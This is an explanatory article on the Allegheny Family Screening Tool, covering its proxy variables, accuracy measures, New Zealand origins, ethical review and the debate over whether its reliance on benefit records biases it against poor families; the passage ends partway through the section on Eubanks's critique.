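# Proxy Variables in Predictive Risk Tools: The Allegheny Family Screening Tool and Bias Against Poor Families

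## Proxies, risk scores and the child-abuse hotline

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that helps hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports about children's safety to investigate. Since August 2016 it has produced a risk score from 1 to 20 for most of the families in those reports. The model cannot measure danger to a child directly, so it uses information from government records that tends to correlate with danger. In the first version (V1), used until November 2018, this information included the family's use of public assistance for people with low incomes, such as cash benefits, food benefits and Medicaid health cover.

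The Allegheny tool became the standard example of such tools partly because it came early and partly because the county published its methods and evaluations. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the first tool of its kind in child welfare. In 2018, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks made it better known by arguing that it counted poverty as a sign of danger to children.

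### From a phone call to an investigation

A referral is a report that a child may be abused or neglected. Referrals can go to ChildLine, the state's 24-hour hotline. Allies for Children's *A Glimpse at the Child Welfare System* explains that they can also go directly to the county's call-screening office. Anyone can make a referral, but teachers, doctors, police officers and others whose work brings them into contact with children are "mandated reporters", who must by law report a reasonable suspicion of abuse. Mandated reporters accounted for 33,447 of the 40,391 people who reported suspected abuse in Pennsylvania in 2022, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Child Protective Services 2022 Annual Report* (2023). School employees were the largest group, with 10,495.

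The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services counted 39,486 reports of suspected child abuse in 2025, and investigators or courts substantiated 11.6 percent of them. Nationally, agencies received 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and "screened in" 47.1 percent, meaning they opened an investigation, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). A referral closed without an investigation is "screened out".

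Pennsylvania has two kinds of report. A Child Protective Services (CPS) report alleges abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, and the county must investigate it. A General Protective Services (GPS) report raises a concern that falls short of the state's legal definition of abuse, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and county staff may investigate it or screen it out. The AFST guides only the GPS decision. GPS reports still make up most of the county's referrals, accounting for 11,751 of 15,768 in 2017 and about 82 percent in a later period described in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Statewide rules from October 2020 limit the county's discretion somewhat by setting out which concerns qualify as GPS reports and which reasons justify screening one out.

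The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *General Protective Services* also lists homelessness and a family's inability to provide basic necessities as possible GPS concerns. Some of these come close to simply describing poverty, so the tool is used on the cases where hardship and danger are hardest to tell apart.

A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. The call screener takes down the caller's account, looks up the family in the county's records, and rates the child's risk (low, moderate or high) and safety (no threat, impending danger or present danger). The screener runs the AFST only after these steps. The model uses records about everyone on the referral, including siblings, parents and the alleged perpetrator, but it doesn't use what the caller said. A very alarming call about a family with few records can therefore get a low score. The screener sees only the highest score among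 the children, then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. Referrals with the highest scores are screened in by default unless the supervisor overrides it.

When a report is screened in, a caseworker visits the family to assess the children's safety and the parents' care. CPS investigations follow a stricter timetable. The county must see the child within 24 hours, interview everyone the report concerns, including the alleged perpetrator, and finish within 60 days, according to the Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2021). A CPS finding, unlike a GPS investigation, can put a parent's name on the state's child-abuse registry. A GPS investigation can still lead to an open case, with continuing supervision and services, and to placement, the removal of a child into foster care. Under V1, about 39 percent of GPS investigations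 ended in an open case, and in about 9 percent the county removed at least one child within 90 days, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Penn Medicine's *Frequently asked questions* explains that a caseworker needs a court's approval to take a child into protective custody, but police officers and treating physicians do not. Investigators and judges do not see the score.

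### Proxy predictors and proxy outcomes

A proxy predictor is a recorded fact used in a model because it correlates with something the model cannot observe. The legal scholar Fagan (2025) gives an example from banking in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*. Divorced borrowers default more often, but US law forbids a bank to refuse a loan because of marital status. The bank's model instead uses a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both variables predict default well, but their predictive power drops to zero when a statistician adds marital status to the model, because they were related to default only through divorce.

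A proxy outcome is a recorded event that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. Courts would like to know which defendants will commit another crime, but nobody has a record of all crimes, so risk tools for courts predict re-arrest. Re-arrest depends on what people do and on where the police look for crime.

The AFST's main proxy outcome is placement within two years of a referral that staff screen in. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, some of whom helped build the tool, make the case for it in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (2018). Placement is directly observable, and they consider it a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Call screeners also don't decide whether a child is placed. If the model predicted something that screeners decide, a high score could bring about the event it predicted. V1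 also used re-referral as a proxy outcome, meaning a new report about a child whose earlier report staff had screened out. People call hotlines for many reasons, and the county later dropped this proxy because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, as its human services department explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

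### Three ways a score can go wrong for poor families

For a child on a referral, let Y = 1 if the child suffers serious harm, and let Z = 1 if the records show the proxy outcome, here placement. Let X be a predictor, some fact in the county's files, and let A = 1 if the family is poor. The county would like to know the probability that Y = 1, but the model estimates P(Z = 1 | X), the probability of placement given that fact.

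The files themselves may be uneven: X is recorded more often for poor families than for others in the same situation. Take a parent with a drug problem. The AFST's data include publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, so a parent who relies on a public clinic leaves a record and a parent who pays a private one may not. In symbols,

P(X = 1 | drug problem, A = 1) > P(X = 1 | drug problem, A = 0).

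Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge the risk, noting that agencies typically hold more data on some families "simply by dint of being poor and on welfare". For other families, the county holds nothing beyond details such as age and address. These families get no score, and in April 2017 they made up about 10 percent of incoming referrals. While V1 was in use, staff screened in 23 percent of unscored referrals, compared with 41 percent of all referrals. This gap is what one would expect if having little data on record protects a family, but it proves little on its own because unscored families may differ in other ways too.

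Uneven outcomes are a separate problem. Here Z is recorded more readily for poor families at the same level of true harm:

P(Z = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) > P(Z = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0).

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 children suffer serious harm, in poor and better-off families alike. Neighbours, teachers and caseworkers notice more of the harm in poor families, so the county removes 30 of the 50 harmed children there but only 15 of the 50 in better-off families. A model trained on placements will rate the risk in poor families as twice as high, even though the rate of serious harm is the same.

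The last possibility is that X is associated with A but not with Y. Within each income group, families with X are no more dangerous than families without it, but both X and placement are more common among the poor. X therefore predicts placement across the whole dataset, much as the surname change predicts default, and the model gives it weight. How bad this is depends on why placement is more common among the poor. If poor children do suffer more harm on average, X improves the model's predictions, but a safe family with X in its file gets a higher score because of its group's average. If they do not, and the difference lies only in what gets noticed, the uneven outcomes raise individual families' scores through X instead of through income itself.

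Chouldechova and colleagues accept that many of their predictors may be proxies for underlying causes. They compare using such predictors to "statistical discrimination", in which a caseworker uses a person's postcode or race to guess at what the caseworker cannot see. In defence, they argue that a model with only provably causal predictors would be less accurate and lead to worse decisions, and that caseworkers without a model make such guesses too.

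All of this can happen without anyone wishing poor families ill. V1 was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of predictors that a formula converts into a probability. The software chooses the weights that best reproduce past values of Z. If a fact about a family correlated with placement in the past, it gets a weight, whatever the reason for the correlation. The model doesn't need a variable for income either, because if developers leave A out, any predictors correlated with A can supply much of the same information.

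The county left race out of the AFST, explaining that including it did not improve accuracy, but conceded that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, are correlated with race. Up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children received a score between 15 and 20, compared with 39 percent of White children. This difference shows that leaving out a variable does not make scores independent of it, though it does not by itself show bias, since the underlying risks might differ.

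### Reading the accuracy figures

Claims about the AFST's accuracy rest on three measures, each of which compares the score with Z. To test V1, Chouldechova and colleagues built a close copy of it and ran the copy on 14,417 records held out from its training. They flagged roughly the top quarter of scores as high risk. This flagged 54 percent of the children whom the county later placed and 20 percent of those it did not. In the years before the tool, the county placed about 13 percent of screened-in children within two years. For 1,000 screened-in children, those rates give the following results.

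| | Placed within two years | Not placed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 70 | 174 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 696 | 756 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a case that the model flags as high risk but in which the predicted outcome does not occur. The false positive rate here is 20 percent, because the model flagged 174 of the 870 children who were not placed. A parent whose family has just been flagged might care more about the share of flagged children who were never placed, which is 174 of 244, or about 71 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that a false positive for placement is not always an unjustified investigation, because a family may need help that stops short of foster care.

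The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen child who was placed a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The copy of V1 reached 0.74. For V1 itself, the county reported 0.70 and called this an accuracy of "70 percent", which is easy to misread as the share of children the model classifies correctly. That share is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. In the table, the model classifies 766 of 1,000 children correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 870 correctly but identify no child at risk.

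Calibration asks whether a score means the same thing for everyone. If S is the score, a calibrated model satisfies

P(Z = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Z = 1 | S = s)

for every score s and every group a. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by race, and the copy of V1 failed at the top of the scale. Among children with a score of 20, the county placed 50 percent of the Black children and 30 percent of the White children. A White child with a 20 ran about the same risk of placement as a Black child with an 18. A model can also pass this test and still produce more false positives in one group than in another. When placement rates differ between groups, some imbalance of that sort is unavoidable.

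They ran similar checks by poverty status and found no strong sign of bias. This is evidence in the county's favour, because it suggests that a given score went with about the same chance of placement whether or not the family was poor. But these checks cannot detect unevenness in the placements themselves. In the invented example, the county removes twice as many children from poor families for the same amount of harm, so a model that rated their risk of placement twice as high would be perfectly calibrated. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment, the "oracle test". They imagine an oracle that knows without error which children will enter foster care, and ask which worries remain. One remaining worry is whether placement tracks maltreatment equally well in every group, which better prediction of placement cannot settle.

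## 2012 to 2016: how benefit records became predictors

The economists behind the AFST had already built a similar model in New Zealand, using the records of families who claimed benefits. In *Vulnerable Children*, Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012) wanted to find young children at risk before anyone reported them, so that services could offer their parents help. They linked the country's benefit records to its child-protection records and tested whether a computer could score a child's risk whenever the family started a benefit or had a change in circumstances.

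### A model of families on benefits

The dataset covered 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had received a main welfare benefit before the child turned two. The model predicted whether a child would have a substantiated finding of abuse or neglect by age five, meaning that a social worker had investigated and gathered clear evidence. The team constructed 224 candidate predictors, such as the share of the previous two years that a caregiver had spent on unemployment benefit, and a selection procedure kept 132. The model had an AUC of 0.76. *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013), a journal article on the same model, reported that 47.8 percent of children in the highest-scoring tenth had a substantiated finding by age five, compared with 1.7 percent in the lowest-scoring tenth.

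Benefit records were attractive because they covered most of the children who later had a finding of maltreatment. About a third of New Zealand children had been in the benefit system by age two, and they included 83 percent of all children with a finding by age five. The rate of findings was 13 percent among children who had been on benefits and 1.4 percent among those who had not. These rates measure only what social workers found, and the team reminded readers that much maltreatment never comes to the authorities' notice.

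Every child in the dataset was on benefits, so the model told families apart by details such as how long a parent had claimed and for what. The bigger problem was that a family that never claimed would never receive a score. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged that benefit status and assessment for maltreatment would "become linked", and they recommended extending the model to all children. They also withheld the model's weights, partly because they expected existing prejudices to lead people to misread them, and advised against compulsory intervention based on a score.

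New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development then tried a model that covered about 94 percent of newborns, whether or not their families were on benefits. *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014) reports that the three strongest predictors were the time a parent had spent on benefits in the previous five years, a sibling's recent contact with child-protection services, and a parent's own contact with those services as a child. The ministry's *Predictive Modelling*, a set of questions and answers for the public, explains that benefit histories were included because their length was a "proxy for exposure to persistent poverty".

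Children on benefits made up 23 percent of newborns in the ministry's test, 79 percent of those with a finding of maltreatment by age two, and 92 percent of the 3,000 with the highest scores. Their share of the highest scores was therefore larger than even their share of known maltreatment. Some of this difference would appear even if the records covered all families equally well, since a high cut-off selects mostly from the group with the higher average risk. But the ministry's analysts also pointed to uneven records, since the model worked best for families with a history of contact with agencies and had little information about other families beyond the birth registration.

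The analysts tried fitting separate models for children on and off benefits and filling the list of 3,000 in proportion to each group's known maltreatment. The share of listed children with a maltreatment finding by age five fell only slightly, from 30.7 to 30.4 percent. Correcting the imbalance therefore barely reduced accuracy if known maltreatment is the right measure, but the analysts said they could not tell whether it was.

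### The study that New Zealand stopped

RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015) reported that the ministry next planned to give risk scores to all 60,000 children born in a year and observe them for two years to see whether the predictions came true. Families would have received only the usual services. In November 2014, the incoming minister, Anne Tolley, ordered work on the study to stop. Her order became public only in July 2015, along with her note on the briefing papers: "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats".

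According to the ministry, Tolley objected to producing risk scores in real time and then not acting on them. That objection had little to do with benefit records, but one of the two scientific reviewers raised a more closely related concern. McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* describes a review by Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician, who thought that such a model would at best reaffirm the child-protection agency's existing knowledge or biases. He warned that it might also lead the agency to pay less attention to communities with the resources to resist an investigation or the ability to hide abuse. The other reviewer, Aron Shlonsky, a professor at the University of Melbourne, called the project "very compelling" and expected scores to reduce individual workers' bias.

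The ministry kept a much smaller project, a trial on about 20 past cases to see whether scores would help social workers handle reports already made. By May 2015, the tool was unlikely ever to be used as Vaithianathan had envisaged, according to AUT's *Economics professor disappointed by limited plans for child abuse prediction tool* (2015).

### The tender in Pittsburgh

In 2014 Allegheny County invited proposals for making better use of its data. That autumn it awarded the contract to a consortium that included Vaithianathan, her colleagues Tim Maloney and Nan Jiang, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) describes the tool's history and design. It includes the team's methodology report, an ethical review and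 the county's response to that review.

The county already had an unusually complete data warehouse, which joined child-protection files to records from other public services. Hotline staff could look families up in it, but they had no consistent way to weigh what they found. A father's recent criminal record might count towards an investigation in one case and go unnoticed in the next. In mid-2015 the team and the county decided to use a model at the hotline instead of scoring children at birth.

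In New Zealand, benefit records had determined which children got a score. The Pittsburgh model instead scored children when someone phoned in a report of suspected abuse or neglect, and it used benefit records as predictors, alongside records from the jail, juvenile probation and mental health services. For the first time in the team's work, having claimed benefits at all could raise or lower a family's score.

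### Choosing what to predict

The New Zealand model predicted substantiated maltreatment, but the team could not do the same in Pittsburgh. Most of the county's referrals are General Protective Services (GPS) reports, for which substantiation is not defined in a very meaningful way. Deaths and near-deaths are clearly defined but too rare to model. Between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral. Staff had screened out 10 of those 21 referrals.

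True maltreatment was out of reach for a more basic reason. To learn which children would come to harm if left alone, a researcher would need records of children whom the county had left alone. But the county investigated about half of all referrals, and what happened to those children afterwards depended partly on what caseworkers did. The team's answer was to model each half separately. One model estimated the chance of placement within two years among children whom staff had screened in, and the other estimated the chance of re-referral within two years among those whom staff had screened out:

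P(placement | X, screened in) and P(re-referral | X, screened out).

Each was meant to capture one kind of good decision. Screening out a family is a good decision if nobody needs to call about them again, and screening one in is good if the danger turns out to be serious. Of the children whom staff had screened out in the past, 53 percent had a new referral within two years and 5 percent entered foster care, compared with 13 percent of screened-in children who entered care.

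The county runs both models on every new referral, before anyone has decided whether to screen it in. The placement model was trained only on families that staff had investigated, but it now also scores many families of a kind that staff used to screen out. If screeners were responding to something in the calls that the files do not record, the files may relate to placement differently for screened-out families than for investigated ones.

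The team knew that their model might predict the county's behaviour instead of danger to children, and they checked it against records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Children whom the hospital treated for a physical assault had received an average placement score of 14.96 out of 20 in the two years before, compared with 11.97 for children treated for an accidental fall. This is good evidence that the scores carry some information about violence, since caseworkers do not decide who arrives at a hospital with injuries. But the comparison did not separate poor families from better-off ones, so it cannot show whether placement exaggerates the risk in poor families.

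### From 800 variables to 112

The team built the models from referrals made between April 2010 and April 2014, which left enough time to look up each family's history before the referral and follow the child for two years after it. The data had 76,964 rows, each covering one child in one referral. For everyone named in a referral, the researchers counted contacts with each public service over periods such as the last 90, 180, 365 and 548 days. They also recorded whether the person had ever used the service, and for how long. Census figures on poverty in each ZIP code brought the total to more than 800 candidate predictors.

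They then fitted a probit regression, a close relative of the logistic regression described earlier. (The report uses both names for the finished model.) A probit differs only in the formula that turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(Z = 1 | X) = Φ(w₀ + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + ...),

where each w is a weight and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The researchers entered the variables in 13 blocks, beginning with the child's age and other characteristics. Three of the blocks consisted of public welfare histories, one for the alleged victims, one for other children and one for alleged perpetrators.

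The team used t-ratios to decide which variables to keep. A t-ratio is a variable's estimated weight divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The further the ratio is from zero, the harder it is to attribute the weight to chance. The team first dropped every variable with a ratio below 1.6. This is a lenient test. If the sign is ignored, a variable with no connection to the outcome would pass about 11 percent of the time, so nearly 90 out of 800 such variables would pass.

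In the second, stricter test, the researchers refitted the model on 50 random samples, each 30 percent of the size of the full data, and kept variables with t-ratios above 2.2. Standard errors are about 1.8 times as large in a sample of that size, so a variable would need a t-ratio of roughly 4 in the full data to exceed 2.2 in a typical sample. The researchers call both cut-offs rather arbitrary and say they chose them by trial and error. Siblings in one referral share most of their data, which makes ordinary standard errors too small and t-ratios too large, so some weak predictors may have been kept.

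The final models used 112 variables, 71 in the placement model and 59 in the re-referral model, with some in both. An appendix names nearly all of them, including the following measures of benefit receipt.

| Programme | Placement model | Re-referral model |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP (food) | 6 | 2 |
| TANF (cash) | 6 | 1 |
| SSI (disability income) | 4 | 3 |
| Other medical assistance | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 15 |

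One TANF measure appears in both models, so the 31 entries in the table represent 30 separate benefit variables, or about 27 percent of the 112. The placement model also has two variables for living in a ZIP code with a high poverty rate. Only one of the 31 entries describes the child whose risk the model estimates. The rest concern parents, alleged perpetrators, other adults and other children on the referral.

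### Why the weights cannot be read one by one

A count of variables does not show how much each one matters or whether it raises or lowers scores. The appendix gives no weights, only a note that the county provides them on request. The model's designers also warn that even researchers cannot interpret the list and its weights, because the model was built to predict placement, not to explain it. A strong predictor may be missing from the list because another variable carried the same information.

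The benefit variables show why. The placement model includes the share of time that other children on the referral spent on SNAP over the last year, over the last two years and over the last three. These measures overlap heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two-year share has a weight of +0.8 and the three-year share a weight of −0.6. Three families then get the following contributions to their totals:

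- On SNAP for all three years: 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2.
- On SNAP for the last two years only: 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × ⅔ = +0.4.
- On SNAP three years ago but not since: 0.8 × 0 − 0.6 × ⅓ = −0.2.

A family that has received food benefits throughout still scores higher than one that never claimed them, so someone who saw only the −0.6 might wrongly conclude that the benefits lower the score. Seeing only the positive weight would be just as misleading.

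A better way to measure the effect of benefit records is to score the same families with and without those records. The 2017 report includes this kind of comparison for race but not for benefit records, which the county removed from later versions of the tool.

### From a probability to a score of 1 to 20

The team ranked the predicted probabilities from each model and cut the ranking into 20 equal parts. A child in the top 5 percent for placement gets a placement score of 20, and a child in the bottom 5 percent gets a 1. A score of 20 is a position in a ranking and does not mean that placement is certain, or even likely.

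Every child on a referral gets two scores, one from each model, and the screener sees the highest score. If one child scores 12 for placement and 9 for re-referral, and a sibling scores 7 and 16, the screener sees 16. The county investigates referrals rather than individual children, and its staff must assess every child named in a call, so an average could hide one child in danger among safer siblings. The models score all the children alike because staff had told the researchers that the label "victim" was somewhat arbitrary.

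Using the highest score among a family's children raises the average. If each family had one child, the average would be 10.5. When the team calculated scores for past referrals, the yearly averages ranged from 13.0 to 13.5. A family with many children has more chances of a high score, although siblings' scores are usually close because they share so many records.

The placement score also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" alert if any child's score passed a threshold, though a supervisor could override it. The county set the threshold to catch as many as possible of the referrals involving a child who had died or nearly died from maltreatment, and it caught 49 percent of them. That figure is little evidence that the score could predict these deaths and injuries, because most of them had happened before the referral or around the same time.

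### What the mandatory group looked like

The team applied the finished model, without race, to past referrals and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Share of referrals | Placed within two years | Screened in at the time | Black children's share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 24% | 19.3% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 36% | 32.7% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 49% | 41.0% |
| Mandatory | 24% | 22.3% | 75% | 51.4% |

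The model clearly separates the groups, since placement was about 12 times as common in the mandatory group as in the low group. Still, the mandatory group's placement rate was 22.3 percent, so 77.7 percent of its children did not enter foster care within two years. Out of 1,000 children on referrals, 240 would fall into this group. About 54 of them would be placed, a little over half of the 97 placements expected among all 1,000 children, and the other 186 would be false positives.

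Screeners without the tool had already chosen to investigate 75 percent of the mandatory group. The alert therefore adds investigations for at most the remaining quarter, about 60 children in every 1,000, and fewer if supervisors override it. It does not send caseworkers to 186 families who would otherwise not have been investigated. The number of those 60 children who would go on to be placed is not in the table, but it matters more for judging the rule than the overall rate of 22.3 percent.

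### With race and without it

The county had decided to include race only if it made the predictions substantially more accurate, so the team built the model with and without it. The placement model's AUC was 0.77 with race and 0.76 without, figures that the county later corrected downwards. Both versions put the same 49 percent of the death and near-death cases in the mandatory group. Including race slightly widened the difference between the mandatory and low groups, making placement 14 times as common in the mandatory group instead of 12 times.

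Removing race from the model had a larger effect on who landed in each group. Black children's share of the mandatory group was 3.76 times their share of the low group with race in the model, and 2.66 times without it. The team recommended the version without race, and the county adopted it.

But most of the difference remained. Without race in the model, about 33 percent of Black children on referrals fell into the mandatory group, compared with about 19 percent of other children, based on the shares in the table. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in the risk of placement. It also illustrates redundant encoding, in which the remaining variables carry much of the same information as the removed one. The researchers therefore asked the county to keep monitoring the results for racial disparities.

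### The ethical review

Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review of the planned tool from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published it with the methodology report. Dare and Gambrill concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate if the county followed their recommendations. They also saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

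Their main argument is that the county cannot avoid making these decisions. Screeners will make mistakes about families with or without a model, so the fair test is whether they make fewer with one. If they do, refusing to use it means more needless investigations and more children left in danger. This argument holds only if the model is more accurate than the alternatives. The methodology report gives evidence that it is more accurate than simple rules. Flagging every referral in which someone had at least two earlier referrals in the past year selects 21 percent of cases, and 15 percent of those led to placement. When the model selected the same number of cases, 27 percent led to placement.

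The model's advantage looks smaller when it is compared with the screeners. Staff investigated 48 percent of GPS referrals, and 13 percent of the children they screened in were later placed. The model's high and mandatory groups together make up 51 percent of referrals, with a placement rate of about 15 percent. This comparison is rough because investigation makes placement more likely, which inflates the screeners' results, and the team used many of the same referrals to build the model, which inflates the model's. All of these figures use placement as the measure of accuracy.

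Dare and Gambrill also thought it important that the model runs only after someone has called the hotline. The call gives the county some reason to look into a family, which it would not have if it scored children at birth. They noted that people may have no real choice about consenting to share their information if they cannot get essential services otherwise. This is the closest the review comes to discussing the use of benefit records. The county replied that consent was not a relevant concern because it already had the right to use the data and its screeners could already see them.

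The reviewers, Dare and Gambrill, compared the tool's potential racial bias with that of predictive policing. If police stop young Black men more often, a model trained on stops will send police back to stop more of them. Dare and Gambrill accepted that the county's data might contain a similar bias, but argued that the consequences were different because a high score leads to a closer look and an offer of help instead of punishment. This argument holds only if families experience an investigation as help. The methodology report itself says that investigations can harm families, and the reviewers made their approval depend on supportive services, trained staff, adequate funding and continued monitoring.

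The county described the two reviewers as independent, but both had been members of the consortium that bid for the contract, and Dare had been the ethics specialist on the 2012 New Zealand project. These ties make the review weaker evidence of outside approval than the county's description suggests, though they do not invalidate the reviewers' arguments.

The review says little about poverty. It acknowledges that people already draw negative conclusions about poor parents, but otherwise treats poverty mainly as a possible innocent explanation for racial differences. If Black children enter foster care more often because their families are poorer and need more help, the difference may reflect need and not bias. The review does not consider whether the county might be quicker to remove a child from a poor family than from a better-off one when the danger is the same.

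## 2018: Eubanks's case against the tool and the county's reply

The best-known criticism of the AFST focused on poverty, which the ethical reviewers had said little about. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Eubanks argued that the tool marks parents as dangerous because they are poor. Her chapter on Pittsburgh drew on a year of reporting. The county invited her in, and she interviewed its managers, sat with call screeners as they worked, and talked to parents the county had investigated.

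*Wired* magazine printed an excerpt from the book on 15 January 2018. The county published a response on 31 January, and its Department of Human Services still says on its website that the excerpt had "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) replied on her website on 16 February. She restated her case that November in *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, published in *Scientific American*. Many of the county's answers also appear in the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), which it updated that August.

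### Two boys and two scores

In November 2016, three months after the launch, Eubanks shared a desk with a call screener named Pat Gordon. According to the *Wired* excerpt, they read the files of two poor White families and competed to guess the scores.

Eubanks calls the first child Stephen. He was six, and his mother had told a county-funded therapist that somebody had put him out on the porch one November day. She didn't know who, and she feared he had been abused. The therapist reported this to the hotline, and the county screened the report out. A week later, a worker at a homeless services agency reported that Stephen was dirty and that his mother was rumoured to be using drugs. The child welfare office had no other record of the family. Eubanks calls the second child Krzysztof. He was 14, and a case manager visiting his home had found a broken window, a broken door, a cold and cluttered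 house and a smell of pet urine. His family had a long history with county programmes.

The AFST gave Stephen a 5 and Krzysztof a 14. Eubanks thought this defied common sense, because a teenager in a cold, dirty house scored almost three times as high as a small boy who might have been abused and might be homeless.

V1's design explains much of the gap. The mother's fear of abuse was reported in the call but was not in the files, so it could not affect Stephen's score, and his family's short file gave the model little data. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, county trainers told screeners that a score reflects nothing about the current allegation. A 5 was therefore not supposed to mean that Stephen was safe. The two cases show how a family with a long file can score higher than one with a more alarming call, but both families were poor, so the comparison does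 not show how poverty itself affected either score.

Eubanks also got to know Angel Shepherd and Patrick Grzyb, a couple who had raised their children with little money. In the early 2000s the county investigated Patrick for medical neglect after he could not afford antibiotics for his daughter. Anonymous callers later reported the couple over Angel's daughter, Harriette. Data & Society's announcement of a talk by Eubanks, *Databite No. 106*, mentions a Pennsylvania family who lived in daily fear of losing their daughter because they fit a statistical profile.

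The antibiotics case happened long before the AFST existed, so it shows how poverty can put a family on file but not what the tool did. It would also have had little effect on a V1 score. V1's counts of past referrals and placements go back 18 months at most, its measures of time on benefits go back three years, and only seven variables have no time limit. One of those seven records whether a parent had ever received TANF, which could include the parent's own childhood if the records went back far enough. V1's published variable list therefore supports a much narrower claim than the one in a review of the book by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, which describes a tool that uses events from the childhoods of parents and even grandparents.

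### A quarter of the variables

Eubanks's most quoted figure is that a quarter of the AFST's variables are direct measures of poverty, by which she means the use of benefits such as TANF and SNAP. The published variable list for V1 supports her figure. Benefit records make up 24 percent of the 130 entries in V1's two models, or about 27 percent of the variables if each is counted once.

She said another quarter of the variables measure contact with juvenile probation and the child welfare office, two systems that deal mostly with poor and working-class families. The list has 25 such entries, or about a fifth. Roughly half of the entries describe the household and the referral, such as the children's ages, the number of parents and whether a relative made the call. Eubanks's conclusion that the tool mostly measures how many public resources a family has used is therefore an exaggeration, at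 least by a simple count of variables.

But a count of variables cannot settle the matter without their weights. Eubanks asked the county and the developers for the weights. She says they refused, which seems to conflict with the 2017 methodology report's offer to provide them on request.

The county's main answer was that receiving benefits often lowers a score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said that benefits such as SNAP and TANF are "protective" for 45 percent of families, meaning that these families score lower than similar families who do not receive them. The effect depends on which people in the referral received benefits, what kind they received, and how long ago and for how long they received them. Eubanks replied that benefits must then raise the score for the other 55 percent. This slightly overstates the case, because benefits might not change the scores of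 some of those families.

Her reply does point to a real weakness in the county's figure, which gives the direction of the effect and not its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that benefits lower the score by 1 point for 45 families in every 100 and raise it by 3 points for the other 55. The average change is

(55 × 3 − 45 × 1) / 100 = +1.2 points,

so poor families as a group score higher even though benefits help nearly half of them. The comparison with "similar families" also leaves something out. A parent on Medicaid who gets drug treatment at a public clinic has treatment records as well as benefit records. If the similar family has the same treatment records, the comparison misses their effect on the score.

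The 45 percent figure refutes the claim that V1 treated any use of benefits as a danger sign, though benefit records may still have raised poor families' scores on average. The county could have calculated the average effect from the weights and files it had, but neither its FAQ nor the methodology report gives it.

### Families who pay privately

Wealthier parents may hire a nanny or see a private doctor about an addiction. Eubanks argued in Scientific American that the county's data warehouse has no record of these services because the parents pay out of pocket or through private insurance. As a result, she expected poor families to get more scrutiny than they deserved, and she thought the tool might miss abuse and neglect in middle-class homes.

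The addiction example fits V1 well, since both of its models count publicly funded drug or alcohol treatment for everyone on the referral. The nanny example fits less well, because no variable on the list measures childcare. V1 also did not use school records, though critics sometimes list them among its sources. The developers left them out because only some local school districts shared data with the county.

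The county objected to the suggestion that the tool targets poor families. But Erin Dalton, who ran the department's data office, had told Eubanks in an interview: "We definitely oversample the poor. All of the data systems we have are biased." Dalton added that the data could still help protect children. The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether records that cover poor families more fully than others are good enough for deciding whom to investigate.

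In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services also argued that the tool uses only data that screeners could already see. This is a fair point about privacy. It also means that the uneven coverage predates the AFST, since a screener who looked up a family in 2015 would have found the public treatment records and missed the private ones too.

Screeners could already see these records but had used them inconsistently, whereas V1 applied the same weights to every family. That consistency is an improvement if the records are sound evidence, but it turns an occasional unfairness into a systematic one if records are missing for families who pay for services privately.

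### Predicting decisions instead of harm

Eubanks next objected that both proxy outcomes measure decisions, not harm. The community decides whether to make a re-referral, and the agency and the courts decide on placement. She accepted that the developers chose placement out of necessity and without ill intent.

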